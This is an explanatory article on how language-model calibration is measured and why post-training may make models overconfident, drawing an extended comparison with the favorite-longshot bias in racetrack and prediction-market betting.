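# Systematic miscalibration in preference-trained language models and how to diagnose its causes

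## What does it mean for a language model to be well calibrated?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by repeatedly choosing a piece according to those probabilities. Chat assistants are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An assistant's confidence in an answer can show in its wording ("it is probably Lima"), and engineers can often estimate it from the probabilities. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Miscalibration is a systematic gap between confidence and accuracy. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

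Language models are often less well calibrated after post-training than before it. This could have several causes. Part of post-training rewards answers that human raters like, so if raters like confident answers, models may have learned to produce them. Other causes could produce the same miscalibration, much as rival economic theories of betting odds fitted the same data. Identifying the cause requires first specifying which quantity is miscalibrated, and relative to what, because "the model's confidence" can refer to several different quantities.

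### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is defined over a large collection of answers. One wrong answer at 70% confidence is not evidence of miscalibration, because a well-calibrated model would get about three in ten such answers wrong.

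Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may also not help users find its mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives 60% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model B gives 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. It is badly overconfident, because its average confidence is about 97% and its accuracy is 60%, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out all 40 mistakes.

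Model B has discrimination, which model A lacks, because its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half. Model B scores 1, the maximum, and model A scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so shifting or stretching all the confidences doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same.

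A forecast can be well calibrated without being very useful. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of a weather forecast for Seattle on the Fourth of July that repeats the historical record for that date. Such a forecast is calibrated by construction, but the range of outcomes it predicts is often too wide to be of much help.

Model B's failing is also easier to fix. A lookup table that changed its 99% to 100% and its 95% to 0% would make its confidence perfect. No table can help model A, because it gives the same confidence to every answer, right or wrong.

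### The reliability diagram and the calibration error

A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal where the model is overconfident and above it where the model is underconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

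ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total, accₖ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and confₖ is the bin's average confidence. Ten bins of equal width are the most common choice, and the value shifts somewhat with that choice. Three bins are enough to do the sum by hand. Take a model that has answered 1,000 questions:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
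|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 200 | 0.30 | 100 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.60 | 180 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 410 | 0.82 | +0.08 |

The bins hold 20%, 30% and 50% of the answers, so ECE = 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by eight percentage points.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE alone therefore can't show whether training has made models overconfident. If the confidences in the table stay the same but the accuracies change to 0.22, 0.52 and 0.82, the model is overconfident by 0.08 in every bin, and its ECE is still 0.08. If the accuracies are instead 0.38, 0.68 and 0.98, the model is underconfident by 0.08 in every bin, and its ECE is the same.

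The remedy is to also report the signed gap, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy. It is +0.08 for the overconfident version and −0.08 for the underconfident one. But for the model in the table it is zero, since average confidence is 0.69 and 690 of the 1,000 answers are right. The errors at the two ends cancel, so the signed gap cannot replace ECE either. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in neural networks, reports signed and unsigned errors side by side for this reason. (It uses the opposite sign convention, with positive values for underconfidence.) *V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. For the model in the table, each part is 0.04.

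Overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others when results are averaged. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models six sets of questions and asked for a numerical confidence in each answer. Overall, the models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine points. But nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading passages, while they tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test. The average gap on a mixed set of questions therefore depends a good deal on how many of them are hard.

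### Scores that reward the true probability

ECE has another weakness. Model A, with its 60% on everything, has an ECE of zero. A developer who trained a model to minimize ECE alone could end up with exactly that. The Brier score is harder to satisfy:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The score reflects calibration and discrimination together. Model A gets 0.24. Model B gets 0.36, because its 40 wrong answers at 95% cost it dearly, but with the lookup table applied it would get a perfect 0.

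The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which reporting one's true probability is the best policy. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way of scoring forecasters that a dishonest one could not play. A few lines of algebra show why his rule works. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is right with probability q and reports p. The expected penalty is

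q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so any other report has a higher expected penalty. With q = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If we replace the square with the plain distance |p − y|, the expected penalty at q = 0.7 becomes 0.7 − 0.4p. The penalty is 0.42 for honestly reporting p = 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty with p = 1, so the best policy is to exaggerate. A scoring rule can therefore produce overconfidence without anyone intending it, even in a forecaster who knows that the chance is 70%.

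Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for being certain of something false is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score. Language models are first trained to minimize the logarithmic score.

### Where the confidence comes from

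All these measures need a confidence for each answer, and there are several ways to get one.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assign each a probability. On a multiple-choice question, researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer belongs. For a longer answer, they multiply the token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Because each extra token lowers the product, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which in this case is 0.71. In free-form answers, the model also has to divide its probability between different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What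 They Know*. A low token probability may therefore reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than the fact.

Kadavath and colleagues proposed a way around this called P(True). The model first produces an answer. The researcher then shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". This probability still comes from inside the model, but it concerns whether the answer is correct, not how it is worded.

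The other methods use only the model's written text, so they also work on commercial systems whose probabilities are not available to users. When prompted, the model can give its confidence as a percentage or on a verbal scale. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and converted the steps to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

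A researcher can also let the model hedge in ordinary prose, but working out what the hedges mean requires human readers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, recruited ten people in each of seven languages to read hedged answers and mark the lowest and highest confidence that each one conveyed. The average range in English was 23 percentage points wide. Japanese readers took the most confident phrases to express less certainty than readers of the other languages did. A word like "probably" therefore conveys a range of probabilities, which varies with the reader.

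These signals can disagree within one model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the chat version of Qwen3 30B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and asked for its confidence in each of the four options in turn. The ECE was 0.19 using P(True), 0.57 using the verbal scale and 0.68 using the verbalized percentage. Because three of the four options are always wrong, a model that reports fairly high confidence in every option will have an ECE that large. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested several chat models on harder ten-option questions and found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same questions.

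A model can assign the same answer a different token probability depending on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and measured the token probability of each one after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The ranking of the answers changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76. This matters when comparing a model before and after training, because the two versions usually get different prompts.

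A claim that a model is overconfident seems incomplete unless it specifies which confidence signal was measured and which prompt was used. Which signal matters most depends on the purpose. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) observes that users see only the text, so they rely on stated confidence and hedging. Token probabilities matter more for studying how training changed the model.

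### How a chat model is trained

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and the logarithmic score penalizes poor predictions. Because this score is proper, pretraining pushes the model's probabilities toward the real frequencies of what comes next in text. Text contains many errors, so matching these frequencies does not guarantee calibration about facts. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a large base model that received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

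Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the next token in well-written examples of questions with answers. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, but the model now trains on a much narrower selection of text and learns the form of a helpful reply.

Preference training comes next. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, states in this form:

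P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by 1, it predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by 3, about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by maximizing the probability that this formula assigns to the raters' choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

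The formula has no separate term for truth. Correctness raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters notice and prefer it, and the same is true of an appropriate "I'm not sure". The reward is also not a proper scoring rule for the model's confidence, so this stage of training doesn't guarantee that a model that is 70% confident will earn the most reward by saying so. This doesn't imply that raters actually penalize honest confidence reports.

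Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that because every prompt had an unambiguous check, the model's developers did not need a reward model, whose errors could have dominated the training.

Post-training stages and their order vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, follows several open models whose developers published a copy after each stage. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning. Comparing a base model with the finished model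 measures the combined effect of all the stages, so by itself it cannot show that preference training caused a loss of calibration. The intermediate copies allow researchers to examine each stage separately.

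## Why do bettors overpay for longshots, and how were the explanations tested?

Economists have studied a similar miscalibration in racetrack betting. Betting odds imply a probability of winning for each horse, and in 1949 R. M. Griffith noticed that these probabilities were consistently too high for longshots, the horses that seldom win, and too low for favorites. People who bet on longshots therefore lose more on average than people who bet on favorites. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias. Over the following decades they proposed many explanations, but several fitted the odds equally well, so researchers eventually had to look at other kinds of bets to choose between them.

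### How large is the bias?

*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used official records of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001 (a start is one horse running in one race). Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked. Random bets lost 23%, and betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%.

Odds of 100/1 mean that a winning $1 bet brings $100 in profit and the return of the dollar. At American tracks the bettors collectively determine the odds through a system called pari-mutuel betting. The track pools the money bet on all the horses, keeps a percentage known as the track take, and divides the rest among the people who bet on the winner, in proportion to their stakes. Suppose the pool is $100,000, the take is 20%, and bettors have put $8,000 on a certain horse. If it wins, they share $80,000, so each dollar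 returns $10 and the odds are 9/1. In general,

odds = (1 − t) × B / b − 1

where B is the pool, b is the amount bet on the horse and t is the take. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias*, a survey of the theories, call the horse's share of the pool, b/B, its market probability. Here it is 8%. If every horse's market probability matched its true chance of winning, every bet would lose the same percentage on average, namely the take.

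The actual losses are far from equal. With a 20% take, a horse at 100/1 has a market probability of about 0.8%, but bets on such horses lose 61% on average, so the horses win only about 0.4% of the time. On a reliability diagram, longshots would fall below the diagonal and favorites above it. The bias also explains why random bets lost 23%, even though Snowberg and Wolfers left out races with a take above 22%. Someone who picks horses at random bets on longshots more often than the public does.

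The pattern has been stable since Griffith's time and appears in many countries. Snowberg and Wolfers also found it in 2.7 million starts in Australia and 380,000 in Britain, where bookmakers set odds. The few exceptions include Hong Kong and Japan, where two earlier studies found no such bias in 5,343 and 1,738 races. Bettors can't easily profit from the bias, since even bets on extreme favorites lost money in all of Snowberg and Wolfers's data.

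### Two explanations that fit the same odds

Perhaps bettors know the horses' chances and simply enjoy risk. Martin Weitzman developed this explanation in 1965. Bettors who like risk will accept a lower average return in exchange for a small chance of a large win. Economists describe such tastes with a utility function, U(O), which is the value a bettor places on winning at odds of O/1. We can set the scale by giving a lost bet a utility of 0 and not betting a utility of 1. If one horse looked like a better bet than the others, money would flow to it and shorten its odds until the advantage was gone. Once the odds settle, every bet should therefore be exactly as attractive as not betting. For a horse whose chance of winning is p, this means

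p × U(O) = 1, so U(O) = 1/p.

Griffith himself had suggested that bettors misjudge probabilities. In this explanation they have no taste for risk and want only to maximize their expected winnings, but they treat a true chance p as if it were some other number, π(p). A winning $1 bet returns O + 1 dollars, so the odds settle where

π(p) × (O + 1) = 1, so π(p) = 1/(O + 1).

Laboratory experiments make this plausible, since they show that people are bad at telling small probabilities from tiny ones and tend to price bets on them similarly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this finding into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles.

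The table shows the results of applying both formulas to some of the American returns. The calculations don't adjust for the take, and they use the 61% loss as the figure for odds of exactly 100/1.

| Odds | Average return | True chance of winning, p | Utility of a win, 1/p | Perceived chance, 1/(O + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/1 | −18% | 16.4% | 6.1 | 20% |
| 9/1 | −18% | 8.2% | 12.2 | 10% |
| 100/1 | −61% | 0.39% | 259 | 0.99% |

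A bettor who cared only about money would value a winning $1 bet at 100/1 at 101 units, one for each dollar it returns. Under the first explanation, the bettor values the win at 259 units instead. Under the second, the bettor treats the chance of winning as 0.99% instead of 0.39%. Both are increases by a factor of about 2.6. At any odds, the factor is 1/[p(O + 1)] under either explanation, where p is the actual chance of winning at odds of O/1. Both explanations therefore predict the same willingness to pay, which depends only on the product of the win's value and its probability.

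Data on win bets therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations, a problem called observational equivalence. The records show only how often horses win at each level of odds. Each explanation has one adjustable number per level, so both can fit any set of win rates perfectly. With a larger sample, both curves could be estimated more precisely, but neither explanation would fit better.

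Researchers can choose between the explanations by assuming that the curves have a particular mathematical shape, but the answer may then depend on that assumption. In earlier studies of win bets, Jullien and Salanié (2000) favored misjudged probabilities, while Gandhi (2007) favored tastes. In the journal version of their paper, Snowberg and Wolfers note that comparing the bets available in different races could in theory separate the explanations without such assumptions, but that the computation is too demanding in practice.

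Each explanation also covers several more specific ones. Some bettors may enjoy bragging about a win at long odds, which has the same effect on prices as a taste for risk. Others may dismiss a fixed proportion of their losing bets as flukes. Since longshots lose more often, this habit inflates the bettor's estimate of their chances the most.

### Biased odds from unbiased bettors

Other explanations attribute the bias to the way odds combine many people's decisions. Combining them can bias the odds even if bettors have no taste for risk and judge the horses correctly on average. This also matters for language models, because preference training pools the judgments of many raters.

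In 1977 Mukhtar Ali showed that disagreement among bettors is enough to make them overpay for longshots. Suppose a race has two horses and no track take, and all bettors stake the same amount. Those who think horse A's chance is higher than the probability implied by the odds bet on A, and the others bet on B. Let A's true chance be 80%, and let the bettors' estimates be spread evenly between 70% and 90%, so that they are right on average. For the odds to be calibrated, A would need 80% of the money, but at those odds only half of the bettors would bet on A. A's implied probability settles at 75%, because three quarters of the bettors put its chance above 75%. Horse B, the longshot, gets the other 25% of the money, although it wins only 20% of the time.

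Hyun Song Shin's explanation, from the early 1990s, is about bookmakers, who quote fixed odds and bear any losses themselves. A bookmaker with no competitors takes bets from a few insiders, who know which horse will win, and from many outsiders, whose opinions vary widely. Shortening the odds limits what the bookmaker loses to insiders, and the bookmaker shortens them most for longshots. In the simplified version that Ottaviani and Sørensen present, a contract that pays $1 if a horse with chance q wins costs

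√(q / (1 − z))

where z is the insiders' share of the bettors' wealth. If z is 5%, bettors get back an average of 69 cents per dollar on a horse with a 50% chance, but only 31 cents on a horse with a 10% chance. With no insiders at all, the formula still gives 71 and 32 cents. Most of the bias in this version therefore comes from the bookmaker's monopoly and the outsiders' scattered opinions. With perfect competition among bookmakers, the price becomes q/(1 − z), which is the same proportional markup on every horse, and the bias disappears.

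The track take can also preserve a bias that informed bettors would otherwise remove. Suppose that casual bettors have put too much money on a longshot. Informed bettors respond by betting on the favorite, but only until another dollar would no longer make a profit after the take. If the favorite's true chance is 80% and the take is 20%, they stop when its market probability reaches 64%, where a bet on it breaks even. The longshot then has 36% of the money and a 20% chance of winning, so bets on it lose 56% on average. With no take, informed bettors would continue until the favorite's market probability reached 80%. Hurley and McDonough proposed this explanation, known as limited arbitrage, in 1995. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) argues that tracks deceive uninformed bettors to profit from taxing the informed ones who bet against them.

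In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010), the bias arises because bettors have private information and bet at the last moment, without seeing one another's final bets. In their example, two horses look evenly matched beforehand, and each bettor has a two-thirds chance of picking the winner. If horse A receives exactly one more bet than horse B, the other bets cancel out as evidence, and A's chance of winning is two thirds however many people bet. But A's market probability is simply its share of the bets, which doesn't reflect their combined evidence. That share is two thirds with three bettors, when A has two bets, but only 50.5% with 101 bettors, when A has 51. Anyone who saw the final odds could work out that A was underpriced, but betting has closed by then.

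With very few bettors, the same model produces the opposite bias. If only one person bets, that person's horse has a market probability of 100% but only a two-thirds chance of winning. Lotteries show this bias clearly. Ticket buyers know nothing about which numbers will come up, so popular numbers win no more often than others, and people who pick them share the jackpot with more winners.

### The test with exotic bets

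Racetracks also sell more complicated bets, called exotic bets. An exacta names the first two horses to finish, in order, a quinella names the first two in either order, and a trifecta names the first three in order. Snowberg and Wolfers fitted each of the two main explanations to win bets, then used the fitted curves to predict the odds on exotic bets. If bettors like risk, they should like it in an exacta too, and if they misjudge a horse's chance of winning, the same mistake should affect the exacta's price.

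To price an exacta on A and then B, we need the chance that B finishes second if A wins. A standard approximation, the Harville formula, treats the contest for second place as a new race without A:

p(B|A) = p(B) / (1 − p(A)).

With a taste for risk, bettors know the exacta's true chance and value the prize with the utility function from the win bets. The exacta's odds E must then satisfy

p(A) × p(B|A) × U(E) = 1, so U(E) = U(O(A)) × U(O(B|A)).

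Here O(A) is the odds on A to win, and O(B|A) is the odds B would have in the race for second place. With misjudged probabilities, bettors misjudge the chance of each step separately and multiply the results:

π(p(A)) × π(p(B|A)) × (E + 1) = 1, so E = (O(A) + 1) × (O(B|A) + 1) − 1.

According to the second explanation, if horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1, bettors think A has a 1/5 chance of winning and B has a 1/10 chance. If A wins, they put B's chance of coming second at 0.1/0.8, or 1/8. The perceived chance of the exacta with A first and B second is therefore 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, so its odds should be 39/1. For B first and A second, the perceived chance is 1/10 × 0.2/0.9 = 1/45, which gives 44/1. A quinella wins in either order, so its perceived chance is 1/40 + 1/45, or about 4.7%, and its odds should be just over 20/1. The average odds Snowberg and Wolfers observed for such horses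 were 39/1, 44/1 and 20/1.

Bettors accept heavy losses on horses at around 40/1. If they do so because they like risk, they should accept similar losses on an exacta that is equally unlikely to win, so its odds should be shorter than the misperception formula gives. They should also lose more on average on the exacta with B first, which is riskier, than on the one with A first. If they misjudge probabilities instead, they should lose about the same on both, because horses at 4/1 and 9/1 have the same average return.

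Snowberg and Wolfers repeated the comparison for all the winning exotic bets in their sample. They converted each bet's odds into the price of a contract that pays $1 if the bet wins, and checked which explanation predicted a price closer to the actual one.

| Bet | Number of bets | Taste for risk closer | Misperception closer | Average error, taste for risk | Average error, misperception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
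| Exacta | 197,551 | 42.1% | 57.9% | 34.3% | 28.0% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 28.9% | 71.1% | 100% | 57.4% |

Misperception did better on all three kinds of bet, and its advantage was by far the largest on trifectas. But neither explanation was very accurate. Even misperception missed the price of an exacta by 28% on average, and neither explanation accounted well for bets involving horses at long odds.

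The Harville formula might have distorted the comparison. For example, a strong favorite that fails to win may have been injured during the race, which would make it unlikely to come second either. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore estimated the chances of coming second directly from the race results and ran the test again. The misperception model's predictions were now closer for 57.1% of exactas, 51.3% of quinellas and 69.6% of trifectas. Its advantage on quinellas nearly vanished by this measure, although its average error was still smaller.

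Another test used exactas and quinellas together. Once we know that A and B took the first two places, how likely is it that A came first? With a taste for risk, the true chance of any bet is 1/U, so the answer is the chance of the exacta divided by the chance of the quinella:

P(A first, given that A and B are the top two) = U(Q) / U(E)

where Q is the quinella's odds. We can try this on the same two horses. If bettors cared only about money, the formula would give A a chance of 21/40, about 53%, and B a chance of 21/45, about 47%. These add up to roughly 100%, as they should. Snowberg and Wolfers also fitted a simple risk-loving curve to the win bets, in which each extra dollar won on a $1 bet is worth about 1.7% more than the one before. With that curve, A's chance comes out at about 44% and B's at about 37%, which leaves 19% unaccounted for. The curve attributes too much of the exactas'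 long odds to a taste for risk, and so underestimates their chances of winning.

The mistake is clear in the results of 60,288 races. Tracks record odds only for the winning exacta, so the formula tends to give the horse that came first a chance below one half. As a result, its predictions were negatively correlated with the outcomes, while the predictions from misperception were positively correlated.

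### What did the test rule out?

The successful version of misperception assumes that bettors misjudge an exacta one step at a time. Snowberg and Wolfers concede that if bettors instead misjudged the overall chance of the combination, π(p(A) × p(B|A)), prices would be exactly the same as under a taste for risk. In both cases, bettors would treat an exacta with a 2% chance just like a horse with a 2% chance, and both curves already match the prices of the horses. The test can therefore reject the idea that bettors price exotic bets by their overall chance, but it cannot reject every form of misperception or every form of a taste for risk. Snowberg and Wolfers cite laboratory evidence that people tend to evaluate compound gambles step by step.

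They argue that their result also counts against several other explanations, including Ali's, Shin's and limited arbitrage, if these too imply that an exotic bet's price depends on its overall chance of winning. Ottaviani and Sørensen think private information remains a good candidate. An exacta has far more possible outcomes than a win bet, so each outcome attracts fewer bets and random variation has a larger effect on the odds. Their model therefore predicts a weaker bias in exotic bets, as earlier studies had found.

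*What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?* (Moskowitz and Vasudevan, 2020) later compared two kinds of bet on the same 36,609 American football and basketball games. A moneyline bet is a bet on which team will win, and it pays more if the team is an underdog. A spread bet gives the underdog a head start in points, chosen so that each side has about an even chance and the same payout. If bettors overestimated weak teams, both kinds of bet should show the bias. Only the moneyline bets did, and Moskowitz and Vasudevan concluded that bettors' preferences mattered more than mistaken beliefs.

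This result is compatible with Snowberg and Wolfers's, although the two seem to conflict. Bettors who judge the teams correctly but give too much weight to small probabilities would overpay for a moneyline bet on an underdog with a 10% chance. They would favor neither side of a spread bet, because both sides have an even chance. The spread bets are therefore evidence against mistaken beliefs about the teams, but not against a distorted response to known probabilities. Moskowitz and Vasudevan favor a later version of prospect theory, which includes such a distortion as a preference. Snowberg and Wolfers likewise acknowledge that their π(p) could describe a preference rather than a mistake.

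Researchers still disagree about how much differences of opinion contribute to the bias. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012) could explain the bias in their betting data with a model in which about 70% of traders had nearly correct beliefs and the rest had widely scattered ones. Moskowitz and Vasudevan found that differing beliefs could explain the prices in their data, but not the amounts of money bet. Extreme underdogs attracted a much larger share of the bets than moderate underdogs, which is hard to explain if only people with unusual opinions bet on them.

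### Bookmakers and prediction markets

Most online sports betting is at fixed odds, with many bookmakers competing for customers. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, shows that the bias exists there too, using the odds for 56,004 professional tennis matches, and argues that the usual pari-mutuel explanations cannot account for it. If bettors liked longshots enough to accept poor odds on them, a bookmaker who offered those odds would make unusually large profits, and a competitor could take the business by offering slightly better ones. Competition would continue until all bets had the same expected loss, whatever the bettors' tastes or beliefs.

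Whelan's own explanation is that bookmakers dislike risk. A bookmaker can avoid risk entirely by setting odds in inverse proportion to the money bet on each side, because the total payout is then the same whoever wins. But these are pari-mutuel odds, so disagreement among bettors biases them as Ali described. If the true chance is 80% and bettors' estimates are spread between 70% and 90%, the riskless odds again imply 75%. Whelan calculates that bookmakers with a realistic dislike of risk would choose odds close to these. Fixed-odds prices may therefore show the bias even if bettors are right on average and have no taste for risk.

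Bettors also overpay for longshots in prediction markets. On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a probability of about 5%. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices from 2021 to April 2025. The prices were fairly good forecasts overall, but buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. The bias appeared in both thinly and heavily traded markets, though it was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

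Kalshi's records also show who proposed each trade. A "maker" posts an offer, and a "taker" accepts it. Takers lost 31.5% on average and makers 9.6%. Part of the difference is due to fees, which only takers paid during this period. Whelan's separate theoretical paper, *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, shows that fees alone can produce a form of favorite-longshot bias.

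Bürgi and colleagues built a model of this market to see whether disagreement and fees could explain the losses. In the model, traders with strong opinions become takers, and those with milder opinions become makers. If traders are right on average, makers should profit from the takers' extreme opinions and do best on cheap contracts, but makers actually lost money on them. The model fitted the data well only when the average trader also overestimated small probabilities slightly, for example by treating a 5% chance as about 9%. This result depends partly on the assumption that opinions vary equally widely for all events. The model shows that a small misjudgment combined with disagreement could produce these losses, but it leaves out any taste for risk, so it doesn't test whether a liking for longshots could do the same.

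## What could make a trained model's confidence wrong, and why does a calibration curve not say which?

A calibration curve is the line through the points of a reliability diagram. It can reveal a bias in a model's confidence without revealing the cause. In post-training, the bias could come from the raters, the reward model, the training algorithm or the researcher's own questions.

The table lists six candidate causes and the betting explanation closest to each. The comparison helps organize the candidates, but it isn't evidence for any of them, and some of the matches are loose.

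| Cause | What happens | Nearest betting counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Rater taste | Raters like confident answers even when they know these are no likelier to be right | Bettors' taste for risk |
| Rater misjudgment | Raters take confidence as a sign of correctness | Bettors' misjudged probabilities |
| Concentration | Reward optimization piles probability onto the best-scoring answer, even if the reward is accurate | Mechanisms that bias the odds although bettors judge the horses correctly |
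| Damaged estimate | Training worsens the model's internal estimate of its chance of being right | Misjudged probabilities, with the model in the role of the bettor |
| Format effect | The chat format or the wording of the question changes the confidence | Bettors who judge an exacta step by step instead of as a single gamble (a loose match) |
| Measurement artifact | The way researchers measure confidence or accuracy creates the gap | Odds that researchers have not adjusted for the track take |

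### Raters who prefer confidence

Suppose a rater compares two answers with the same content, one of which contains a hedge. The rater may know that the hedge has no bearing on whether the answer is right, but choose the plain one because it is easier to read and use, which is rater taste. Another rater, who cannot check the answer, may choose the plain one because they assume that a confident writer is more likely to know, which is rater misjudgment.

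Raters' choices between answers can't show whether confident wording makes an answer seem more likely to be correct or whether raters simply like it, for much the same reason that win bets could not separate a taste for risk from misjudged probabilities. Suppose a correct answer is worth 5 points to a rater. If confident wording raises the rater's estimate of the chance that the answer is correct from 60% to 80%, it adds 1 point to the answer's score. If the rater simply likes confident wording, that might add 1 point too. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the rater picks the confident version about 73% of the time, and the reward model learns the same 1-point advantage. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave identical responses higher scores when the stated confidence was higher, which both explanations predict.

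If confident answers are more often correct among those raters see, raters who can't check the answers can reasonably prefer confident ones. But once training has made a model write everything confidently, its confidence no longer helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, even though the reward model still rewards it.

A preference for "confident" answers could mean that raters favor emphatic wording, or only that they dislike hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concluded the latter from a study of preference data. Raters who only dislike hedges would teach a model to drop "probably" but not to add "definitely".

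### Changes inside the model

Miscalibration may also have causes other than the raters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. It could reduce its logarithmic penalty by shifting some probability away from its favored answers on those questions. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, and they support that assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

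RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks don't minimize a proper scoring rule, so this argument gives no reason to expect them to preserve calibration, though it doesn't show that they must worsen it either.

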